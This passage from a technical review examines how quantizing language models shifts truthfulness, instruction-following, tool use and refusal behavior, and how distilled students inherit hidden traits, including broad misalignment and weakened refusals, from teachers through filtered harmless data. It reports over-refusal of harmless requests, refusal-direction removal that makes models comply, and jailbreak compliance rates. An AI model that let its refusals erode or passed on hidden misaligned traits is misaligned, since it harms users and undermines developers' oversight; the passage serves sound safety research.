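|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 60.1 | 27.5 | 58.7 |
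| AWQ, 4-bit | 59.6 | 23.3 | 56.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 59.2 | 23.7 | 56.7 |
| AQLM, 2-bit (the better of two) | 59.7 | 44.2 | 51.7 |

The prompt instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and such a reply counts as truthful but uninformative. The 4-bit builds gave informative answers slightly less often than the original model. The 2-bit build gave them much more often without becoming less truthful, so it scores higher than the original on the paper's combined measure, which multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. However, it scores 7 points lower than the original on the multiple-choice version of the test.

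Llama-2-13B lost more in its written answers, where the truthful share fell from 67.8 percent to 64.7 with AWQ and 64.4 with GPTQ. Fu and colleagues also tried DoLa, which chooses tokens by comparing the predictions of a model's early and late layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, DoLa cut the multiple-choice gap between the AWQ version and the original from 2.2 points to 0.6. But it widened the truthfulness gap in written answers from 0.5 points to 3.3, because the original gained more from DoLa.

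Kadadekar's audit included TruthfulQA, but the paper gives no truthfulness score for individual builds. The written answers are also hard to grade. The audit's two judge models agreed on 73.8 percent of TruthfulQA replies, compared with 91.1 percent of AdvBench replies, so a change of 2 or 3 points in truthfulness could depend on the choice of judge.

The losses can be larger below 4 bits. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of Qwen chat models in which truthfulness fell significantly with 2-bit GPTQ.

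### Hallucination, calibration and sycophancy

Besides repeating common misconceptions, a teacher may make up false claims of its own. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tests a method for detecting these made-up claims at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision, and describes hallucination in quantized models as largely overlooked.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 70 percent confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 should be right. This matters when a developer keeps only a teacher's high-confidence answers, because more wrong answers would pass the filter if the teacher were overconfident. Kadadekar examined confidence only as a possible sign of lost refusals.

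*The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested whether quantization changes how much a model's repeated answers differ, which some methods use to estimate the model's uncertainty. The paper collected ten answers to each of 30 TruthfulQA questions from both a Q4_K_M (4-bit) and a Q8_0 (8-bit) build of Mistral-7B. With a strict threshold for counting answers as similar, all ten matched on 2 of the 30 questions in each build. With a slightly looser threshold, all ten matched on 19 questions for the 4-bit build and 8 for the 8-bit build, which would make the 4-bit build look more certain. Based on the strict threshold, the paper concludes that quantization makes little difference. But 30 questions are too few to be conclusive, and similarity was measured by shared pairs of letters, which is a poor guide to meaning.

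No published test appears to measure whether quantization makes a model more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. The gap matters because *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that a teacher's rate of sycophancy predicts its student's, even when the training data are neutral.

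### Instruction-following and ordinary accuracy

The evidence on instruction-following is better because several studies ran both IFEval and ordinary accuracy tests on the same quantized models. The table shows how many points each score changed from the original model's. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Build | Study | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
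|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ 4-bit | Lee and colleagues | −16.0 | −1.9 | −25.3 | −16.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ 4-bit | Lee and colleagues | −10.4 | −1.2 | −15.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q3_K_S | Kurt | −5.0 | −0.7 | −9.3 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Q4_K_M | Kurt | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTQ 4-bit | Kurtić and colleagues | −1.5 | −1.7 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPTQ 4-bit | Kurtić and colleagues | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
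| Llama-3.1-70B, GPTQ 8-bit | Lee and colleagues | −8.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, GPTQ 4-bit | Kurtić and colleagues | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, GPTQ 4-bit | Lee and colleagues | −3.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, AWQ 4-bit | Lee and colleagues | −28.7 | −1.2 | 0.0 | −0.4 |

At 4 bits, the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, lost the most, between a quarter and two-fifths of its IFEval score. Its mathematics score also collapsed, so an ordinary accuracy check would have revealed the damage in both the GPTQ and AWQ builds. The 3-billion-parameter model in the same study lost only 0.8 points with GPTQ and 2.1 with AWQ.

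The quantization format matters as much as the number of bits. Kurt quantized Llama-3.1-8B in three 3-bit formats, which changed its IFEval score by −5.0, −1.7 and +0.2 points. Differences of a point or so mean little, since Kurt's 6-bit build scored 1.3 points below the original and one of the 4-bit builds scored 1.3 points above it. At 8 bits, Kurt's build and all of Kurtić and colleagues' builds scored within about a point of their originals.

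The 405-billion-parameter AWQ build is the most worrying case for anyone choosing a teacher. Its IFEval score fell from 76.2 to 47.5, while its GSM8K score did not change. Four-bit rounding alone cannot explain the drop, because GPTQ builds of the same model lost 3.3 points in one study and none in the other.

Some other results suggest a problem with the software or test setup. In Lee and colleagues' study, an 8-bit GPTQ build of the 70-billion-parameter model lost 8.8 points, while two 4-bit GPTQ builds lost less than 3 each. Rounding error would hurt the 4-bit builds more. The study's scores for the original models are also unusually low. The full-precision Llama-3.1-8B scored 50 on IFEval, compared with 78 or 79 in the other two studies. A different prompt format, such as a missing chat template, could explain the gap and might also make the scores less stable, but this is a guess.

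Kurtić and colleagues had already criticized an earlier version of the study for poorly chosen quantization settings. That version reported that an 8-bit integer build of the 405-billion-parameter model scored 10 points lower than an 8-bit floating-point build on a set of harder tests. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the difference to 0.7 points with better settings. For their own 4-bit builds, they found that random tokens made poor sample text for GPTQ, so they used real questions and answers.

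### Tool use and long tasks

IFEval uses single short requests. Kurtić and colleagues also ran RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 4 bits, the score fell from 82.8 to 81.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 83.3 to 82.2 for the 70-billion-parameter model. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers to 500 difficult requests, the 4-bit versions of all three model sizes scored 0.7 to 1.8 points lower, within the margin of error.

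Tool use shows more damage. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) examined agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Over 114 telecom tasks, a 4-bit build of Gemma-4-31B called nonexistent tools more often than the original did, raising the rate by about 17.6 points on average. The increase was about as large on tasks where the original rarely made this mistake as on tasks where it often did. As the paper's title suggests, the overall task score did not reflect this increase.

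The quantized model mostly invented the same tool names as the original, but more often. Lee and colleagues similarly concluded from their accuracy tests that quantization magnifies weaknesses a model already has. If that holds for a teacher, its occasional mistakes before quantization are good predictors of what its quantized copy will get wrong.

Eight-bit quantization did almost no harm in the agent tests, with one possible exception. On retail tasks, a second Gemma-4 model made more errors in the details it passed to tools, with a rise of 1.4 points at both 8 and 4 bits. The confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 3.0, so there may have been no real change.

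Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) therefore tracks whether a model keeps answering the same questions correctly as its precision falls from 8 bits to 2.

### Broken rules in alignment data

Developers who use a teacher model to generate alignment data usually give it rules. The teacher might have to decline a request without repeating its dangerous details, offer a safer alternative, avoid lecturing the user, and reply in a set format. If quantization makes the teacher worse at following instructions, the teacher will break some of these rules in the student's training data.

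Small losses in instruction-following add up when a model has many rules to follow. Suppose a teacher follows each of ten rules 98 percent of the time, and its quantized copy follows each 96.5 percent of the time. If failures on different rules are independent, the original follows all ten in about 82 percent of its replies and the copy in about 70 percent, a drop of about 12 points from a loss of 1.5 points per rule.

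A developer can run checks like IFEval's on the teacher's responses and delete any that fail. The rules that matter most for safety are harder to check, because deciding whether a refusal includes a dangerous detail takes judgment.

A teacher that grades replies also has to apply rules and recognize which of two answers is safer. The closest evidence comes from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge that Kharinaev and colleagues ran on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 73.9 percent. Its 4-bit versions scored 72.5 with AWQ, 74.6 with a similar method called QUIK, and 63.3 with QuIP#. A full-precision copy whose refusals researchers had removed also scored 73.9, so a model can lose its refusals without losing this knowledge.

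No published test appears to give a quantized teacher and its original the same written principles and count how often each one breaks them.

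## Experiments that isolate the rounding error

A 4-bit model might refuse less often than the original because any change of that size to the weights weakens refusal, or because its particular rounding errors happen to push it toward compliance.

The difference matters to anyone choosing a teacher. If any disturbance weakens refusal, every 4-bit copy of a sensitive model will refuse less, and one audit can cover them all. If the effect depends on the particular rounding errors, one 4-bit copy could teach students to refuse less while another copy of the same model teaches them to refuse more.

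Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some support to the first explanation in *Aligned but Fragile*. They found that small random noise in a model's weights or activations can substantially weaken its safety behavior, but they did not match the noise to a quantizer's errors. Kaya made that comparison in November 2026.

### A paired design with an 8-bit comparison

Kaya tested three chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Each quantized build answered the same prompts as its 16-bit original, always taking the most probable token and stopping after 128 tokens. The main 4-bit format was plain round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights, the default in mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them.

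Kaya used two settings. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and continued a compliant reply whose first eight tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the reply from the beginning, as a teacher normally does when it writes training data.

Kaya first checked how many labels change when the model is essentially unchanged. Running the same 16-bit weights twice produced identical text. The 8-bit builds, whose rounding errors are far smaller than those of 4-bit builds, reproduced only 7 to 35 percent of the original's forced-start replies exactly, and the judge model's verdict changed on 3.0 to 10.1 percent of prompts. These changes mostly canceled out, and the rates of harmful replies moved by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all consistent with no change. The 8-bit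 builds therefore serve as the baseline for judging the 4-bit results.

*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) supports using an 8-bit build as the standard of comparison. In its tests of two decision models, 8-bit builds changed more decisions than restarting the same software did, so they are a stricter standard than a second run of the original. The 4-bit builds changed more decisions than restarting the software, changing the batch size or switching programs did.

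### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table shows how each default 4-bit build differed from its original, in points, as scored by judge models.

| Model | Harmful replies, forced start | Compliance, free start | Refusals of plain harmless requests | Refusals of harmless requests styled as jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | −0.4 | +5.7 |
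| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | +1.2 | −8.6 |

Two of these shifts passed the main tests. When given a compliant opening to continue, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. Without a supplied opening, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8 percent of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. The figures for harmless requests are more tentative, and the last column comes from a comparison that Kaya had not planned.

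Human labels also showed a rise for Qwen2.5-3B, a much larger one of 19.4 points. Its size is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 6.0 to 33.4, but its direction is much better established. Kaya labeled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge's verdicts differed. Only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34 of them, and only the original's was in 9. That net difference of 25 accounts for about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The rest comes from 50 sampled pairs on which the judge's verdicts had matched. Half of those represented 393 prompts, so one of those pairs could move the estimate by 2.8 points.

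The 128-token limit also contributed to the gap between the judge and the human labeler. About 85 percent of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies reached the limit, and many of them opened with a warning, began to comply and then broke off. Kaya counted such replies as harmful, while the judge usually did so only if the harmful content itself appeared. When Kaya tripled the limit for 150 of the prompts, the judged shift was 6.0 points, up from 4.0 for the same prompts at the shorter limit, so cutting off replies doesn't seem to have caused the shift. Kaya was the only human labeler and saw the two replies in each pair side by side, but didn't know which build had produced which.

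After quantization, Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts, but it also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, up from 9.5 to 15.2 percent. Its lower compliance therefore doesn't mean that it became better at recognizing danger. When Kaya forced the model to start its replies to the same jailbreak prompts with a generic compliant opening, the drop in compliance almost disappeared, shrinking to 1.3 points. The change seems to lie in how the model begins a reply.

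A teacher built from this copy of Llama would probably include more refusals, some of them unjustified, in the training data it generates for students, so over-refusal is the more likely risk. Qwen2.5-3B's weakness would show up less often in ordinary data. With no forced tokens, its 4-bit version answered 4.3 percent of the harmful requests, up from 1.6 percent.

On Kaya's first set of 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 points more often than the original model, which would have made it a third case. On 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Llama-3.2-3B's drop shrank from 14.5 points to 10.3 but remained clear.

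### Artificial errors of the same size

To separate the effect of the rounding error's size from that of its pattern, Kaya made 16-bit models whose weights differed from the original's by as much as the 4-bit build's did, but in different patterns. The four-weight example from the first section, with errors of −0.01, +0.02, +0.03 and 0, shows how these controls work.

| Version | Errors in the four weights |
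|---|---|
| Real | −0.01, +0.02, +0.03, 0 |
| Mirrored | +0.01, −0.02, −0.03, 0 |
| Shuffled | +0.03, 0, −0.01, +0.02 |
| Gaussian | +0.012, −0.031, +0.008, −0.015 |
| Half-size | −0.005, +0.01, +0.015, 0 |
| Double | −0.02, +0.04, +0.06, 0 |

The Gaussian errors are random numbers scaled to the right size. The first four versions have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of the squared errors), which is about 0.037 here. Kaya matched this size for every row of every rounded weight matrix. As a check, Kaya also added the real error to the 16-bit weights, which shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points and Llama-3.2-3B by −10.7. The shifts therefore come from the changed weights, not from the software that runs 4-bit models.

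The next table gives the results, again in points, with the forced start for Qwen2.5-3B and the free start for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Error added | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian (three builds) | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
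| Average of the six random builds | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half-size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero, so size alone does not explain why Qwen2.5-3B shifted toward harmful replies. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated effect, though neither mirrored build differed significantly from its original. Both differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error.

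The evidence that the drop depends on which weight receives which error is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled builds shifted by an average of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift, so part of its drop may not depend on how the errors are assigned to weights.

The results also don't show that rounding is especially likely to affect refusal. Llama's random builds ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so a random disturbance can shift refusal considerably in either direction. The effect of a real rounding error may be another draw from a similar range, and six random builds are too few to rule that out. The consequence for a teacher is the same either way, because a build applies the same error to every prompt it answers.

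Other 4-bit methods gave different results for the same models. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies by 4.8 points but left Llama-3.2-3B almost unchanged (+1.0). GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points, but its build of Qwen2.5-3B was broken and was excluded. MXFP4 lowered Llama's compliance by 16.0 points and barely changed Qwen2.5-3B's (−0.7). Q4_K_M had no significant effect on either model.

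Round-to-nearest quantization of Qwen2.5-3B at 5.00 bits per weight, the same as Q4_K_M, raised the model's rate of harmful replies by 4.1 points. Q4_K_M's use of more bits per weight therefore doesn't explain why it preserved the model's safety behavior.

### Why a likelihood check can miss the shift

Multiplying the real 4-bit error by −1, 0.5, 1 and 2 changed behavior almost in proportion to the multiplier. The fitted slopes were +4.6 points per unit for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama-3.2-3B, where one unit is the real error.

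A first-order approximation accounts for this pattern. Let S(W) be a model's average tendency to comply, given its weights W, and let g be the gradient of S, which records how much S changes when each weight increases slightly. Adding a multiples of the rounding error E gives

S(W + aE) ≈ S(W) + a(g · E).

The effect is proportional to a and changes sign when the error is mirrored. Random errors are as likely to make g · E positive as negative, so their effects average out.

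The mirrored build shows how far the approximation is from exact. The part of Llama's shift that reverses with the error is half the difference between its real and mirrored shifts, or (−10.3 − 3.7)/2 = −7.0 points. The part that doesn't reverse is half their sum, or (−10.3 + 3.7)/2 = −3.3 points, and could reflect a general tendency of the model to refuse more when something disturbs its weights.

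The half-size error made Llama-3.2-3B comply 5.8 points less often but increased its average prediction error by only 0.005 per token, from a baseline of 0.203. Kaya thinks a perplexity check, which measures how well a model predicts text, would probably miss such a small increase, so this result is the most useful one for developers who use that check on quantized models.

Rounding error can shift a model's behavior before it noticeably worsens the model's predictions, because the two effects grow at different rates. Kaya measured prediction loss on the original model's own replies, which the original already predicts about as well as any nearby model could. Rounding errors in either direction make the predictions worse, so the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. In these tests, doubling the rounding error multiplied the loss by four to eight but the shift in behavior by only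 about two. Halving the rounding error can therefore make a model look almost perfect on a likelihood test while leaving around half of its shift in refusal.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports a similar relation for individual tokens. Within one model and one body of text, the share of token choices that change is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so reducing the divergence to a quarter would only halve that share. The multiplier varies about fourfold between models and texts, which makes it hard to choose one KL threshold that suits every teacher.

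Likelihood also did not rank the builds by how much their behavior changed. MXFP4 increased prediction error more than any other usable format in all three models, yet it did not change Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start behavior. Kaya didn't run ordinary task benchmarks, which might have ranked the builds better.

All of these results come from models with 3 to 4 billion weights, and the full set of artificial errors was tested in only one setting on each of two models. The main judge was itself a 4-bit Qwen model. Teachers usually sample their replies, while Kaya's main tests always took the most probable token. With sampling, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B differed on 18.9 percent of forced-start prompts, and a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build differed on 19.4 percent. Quantization therefore added little to the randomness from sampling in that setting, where Llama had shown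 no shift.

### Which decisions break

A decision margin is the gap between a model's scores for its top two choices. In the earlier example of a borderline request, it is how much higher the model scores "I" than "Sure" as the first word. Rounding reverses the choice only if it changes the difference between the two scores by more than the margin.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, measured margins in reward models, which score replies and so serve the same function as a teacher that supplies preference labels. They compared the choices of eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on 2,985 pairs of replies before and after quantizing the models to 4 bits. Quantization reversed between 1.1 and 12.3 percent of the choices.

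The formula Φ(−|m|/σ) estimates the chance that quantization reverses a choice, where m is the original model's margin, σ is the standard deviation of the changes in margin that quantization causes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A choice with a margin of σ has a 16 percent chance of reversing, and one with a margin of 2σ has a 2.3 percent chance. In the reward models, 89 to 100 percent of the reversals had margins below 2σ.

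The formula also helps explain why quantization harms small models more. Among the Qwen3 reward models, the share of choices with margins below 2σ fell from 24.9 percent at 0.6 billion weights to 7.0 percent at 8 billion. The formula overestimates the number of reversals in reward models, typically by 20 to 45 percent, but it can greatly underestimate the number in chat models that act as judges. For one 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted that 23.6 percent of choices would reverse, but 37.6 percent did.

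Accuracy can hide these reversals. Quantizing a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B to 4 bits turned 60 correct choices into wrong ones and 59 wrong choices into correct ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.03 points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, round-to-nearest quantization caused 258 new mistakes and 110 corrections. Shewale and colleagues attribute such imbalances to the original model choosing correctly most of the time, which leaves more correct choices to reverse, even though a wrong choice was more likely to reverse than a correct one.

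Hua, Lotfi and Chen found the same link with uncertainty when they studied social bias. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, they tested 50 quantized models, and uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Kaya describes a study of refusals by Razan and Shivam (2026) that examined the margin at the first token of the reply. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. Razan and Shivam also compared real 4-bit errors with random noise in the weights, and the noise model predicted too few reversals. This is consistent with the reward-model results because Shewale and colleagues took σ from the quantized models' own scores. Their formula therefore already included the real size of the disturbance, which random weight noise may underestimate.

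Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) argue instead that quantization mainly shrinks margins. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on small decision models, they describe the new margin as m′ = cm + b, where m is the original margin and c is usually below one, and use the fitted line to predict how often decisions reverse in 16 language models. Kaya adds that Wu et al. found that quantization affected some kinds of decision more than others.

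Shrinking the margin cannot reverse a choice on its own. If c is 0.9 and b is zero, a refusal's margin of 0.1 shrinks to 0.09, and the model still refuses. If b is −0.2, the same margin becomes −0.11 and the model complies. A compliant reply with a margin of −0.1 moves to −0.29 and stays compliant. This b can only turn refusals into compliance, so a small steady shift could change a teacher's overall refusal rate. Random scatter around the line would produce reversals in both directions.

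Shrinking played a smaller role in later tests. *Sirius-Tiamat* found that rounding shifted the margins of a small encoder rather than shrinking them. Shewale and colleagues found shrinking in reward models, but accounting for it didn't improve their predictions of which choices would reverse.

### The refusal direction can survive a change in refusals

Researchers have also looked for the effect of rounding inside the model. They average the model's internal activity over many harmful requests and subtract the average over many harmless ones. The result, r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless), is the refusal direction.

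*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared this refusal direction before and after compression in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99 after 8-bit or AWQ quantization, but between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Removing the direction from a compressed Llama-2 model's activations made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, so the direction still controlled refusal.

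Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models stay safe because they keep the direction. However, they report attack success rates only for the original and pruned models, and rely on earlier studies for the safety of quantized models.

Kadadekar's audit seems to contradict that conclusion, since its quantized builds kept the direction even where refusals had apparently collapsed. The longer account in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 146* (2026) gives Mistral-7B as the clearest example, with similarities of 0.998 and 0.999 in two builds that the audit flagged as dangerous. But Mistral's apparent losses came from keyword counts that missed most of its refusals. The audit also ran the original models in different software from the AWQ and GPTQ builds. The internal tests loaded both from Hugging Face versions, so any loss caused by the change of software would not show up in them.

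Even a real loss of refusals could leave the direction intact. Suppose rounding adds the same vector d to the model's activity for every request. Both averages move by d, and the difference between them stays the same:

(μ(harmful) + d) − (μ(harmless) + d) = r.

Suppose a model refuses when a request's activity along the refusal direction reaches 2.0, and rounding lowers that activity by 0.3 for every request. The similarity between the refusal directions before and after rounding would still be exactly 1. A request at 5.0 would still get a refusal, but one at 2.1 would drop to 1.8 and get an answer. The similarity score also ignores the length of the direction and any changes in the later layers that turn it into words.

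Kaya looked for such a movement by measuring each model's activity along the original refusal direction just before it continued or began its reply. In the settings where behavior had shifted, the real errors lowered Qwen2.5-3B by 0.80 and raised Llama-3.2-3B by 0.13, as expected. But a Gaussian error lowered Qwen2.5-3B by 0.66 without making it significantly more compliant, and the doubled error lowered Llama by 0.33 even though it produced the largest drop in compliance. Movement along this direction may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't predict which builds will change.

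Kadadekar's three other internal tests did no better. One measured the model's uncertainty about its first token. In Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ raised this uncertainty slightly, from 2.47 to 2.54, and GPTQ lowered it to 2.08, yet both builds refused less in the audit. A second measured the model's confidence in that token, which carries almost the same information. A developer who treated high confidence as a sign of safety would have preferred the GPTQ build, which had lost more refusals than the AWQ build.

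The third test found larger errors in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. The ratios were 1.46 and 1.52 for the two builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 1.19 for the Phi-2 build on the hidden-danger list. The test measured absolute errors, so these neurons may have larger errors only because their activity is larger.

Where the errors occur may matter more than their average size. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou report that the loss of refusals under cache rounding depends on whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with those that have unusually large activations. By analogy, such overlap might explain why two sets of rounded weights with equally large errors behave differently.

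## What students take over from altered teachers

If quantization makes a teacher more compliant, even its replies about algebra or cooking could contain traces of that change. To test whether students learn from such traces, researchers have deliberately changed a teacher's behavior and trained students on its harmless output. These experiments did not use quantization to change the teachers, so applying their results to a quantized teacher is an inference.

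### Preferences hidden in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes the experiments in full.

In the best-known experiment, the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved owls. Cloud and colleagues had the teacher continue lists of numbers, collected 30,000 continuations, deleted those that broke the required format, and kept a random 10,000 of the rest. The remaining text used only 16 distinct characters, all digits, spaces or basic punctuation. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on these lists, without the system prompt.

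Across 50 wordings of the question, the model named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred owls. In the main test, students moved toward their teacher's choice for all ten animals and trees. Numbers from a teacher with no system prompt had no such effect, and numbers from a teacher that preferred another animal left the owl rate unchanged or lowered it. The shift therefore came from the teacher's trait, not from training on numbers in general.

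Cloud and colleagues then repeated the test with harmful behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws. Earlier researchers had found that such training makes a model broadly misaligned, so that it may even endorse crime and violence in unrelated conversations. This teacher also wrote lists of numbers, and the filter removed any list containing one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 percent of the time. The original GPT-4.1 never did, and students of two harmless teachers that had been trained on similar code did so less than 1 percent of the time. The student of the misaligned teacher also gave slightly more false answers on TruthfulQA.

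A third experiment comes closer to how developers make training data. The misaligned teacher solved school mathematics problems step by step. The filter deleted every solution that had a wrong answer or that a judge model flagged as even mildly suspicious, which removed 56 percent of the total. The student trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers about 8 percent of the time, including some that recommended murder.

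The filters might have missed subtle references to the trait, so Cloud and colleagues read the most common outputs themselves and had a model judge the data. They also put the training examples in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, and its preferences did not change. If the examples had contained readable hints, the model should have been able to use them.

These teachers had much stronger traits than most quantized models acquire. The owl teacher had instructions to let its love of owls influence every answer, while quantizing a model to 4 bits typically changes its refusal rate by a few percentage points.

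### Teachers and students built from different models

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models (the models before the experiment's own training). GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably pass preferences to one another, and transfer between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B was also unreliable. Preferences did pass reliably between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which an OpenAI developer has said started from the same weights.

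This matters for quantized teachers because a quantized copy is about as close to its original as a teacher can be. A developer who uses a 4-bit copy of a model to train the full-precision version meets the condition for hidden transfer almost perfectly. Developers more commonly distill a large model into a small one, and a large quantized teacher usually does not meet the condition when the small model comes from a separate training run.

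A shared starting point makes it much easier for a student to take over a teacher's trait, but it isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used several versions of small research models, some with different starting weights and some with the same training text in a different order. They trained teachers to favor an animal, had them write numbers, and trained students under many settings. The table shows how many students favored the animal more than every control student did, and by how much.

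| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

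Transfer between different models was usually tiny, although a few students changed much more. Some pairs transferred far more strongly in one direction than in the other. All of these models are hundreds of times smaller than a typical teacher, so the exact figures are a poor guide to commercial distillation.

Ordinary text may transfer more of a teacher's behavior between unrelated models than numbers do, because it can vary in meaning and style. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that a student learned an unsafe habit from a teacher agent's records of safe tasks, even after strict keyword filters removed any mention of the habit.

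### Harmless replies from teachers with weakened refusals

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the question of refusal. They weakened the refusals of two teachers, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to five degrees. The original and weakened versions of each teacher answered the same harmless prompts, drawn from a pool of 1,000. The researchers then trained one student on each set of answers, using the same model as the teacher. GPT-4.1 judged the teachers' and students' responses to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

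The transfer ratios compare each student with a control student that learned from the unweakened teacher. The table leaves out the mildest setting because the Qwen teacher and its student each moved by one point there, which makes their ratio of 1 meaningless.

| Setting | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Ratio | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweakened (control) | 1% | 2% | | 4% | 6% | |
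| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

At the strong settings, some of the teachers' behavior almost certainly transferred. The Qwen2.5 student complied with 60 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 92 percent for its teacher, although the student's training data contained no harmful requests. The Llama-2 student was much more resistant. At the moderate setting, its teacher complied with 45 percent of the requests, while the student complied with only 5 percent.

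Quantization rarely does this much damage. The mild Qwen setting, where the teacher's compliance rose from 4 to 23 percent, better matches the larger losses in the audits, such as SmolLM3-3B's rise of 17.5 points at 4 bits. In that Qwen setting, the student complied with 12 requests out of 100 and the control student with 6. Treating the two sets of replies as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about −2 to +14 points for the difference. The true transfer ratio could be anything from zero to about 0.7, so 100 prompts are too few to establish that any transfer took place.

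It would take about 350 prompts per student to distinguish 12 percent from 6 percent in four experiments out of five. Smaller losses would take far more prompts to detect. With a ratio of 0.3, a 6-point rise in the teacher's rate would raise the student's by about 2 points, and distinguishing 8 percent from 6 percent would take roughly 2,500 prompts. These estimates ignore chance differences between training runs, which König and colleagues could not measure because they had only one student per setting.

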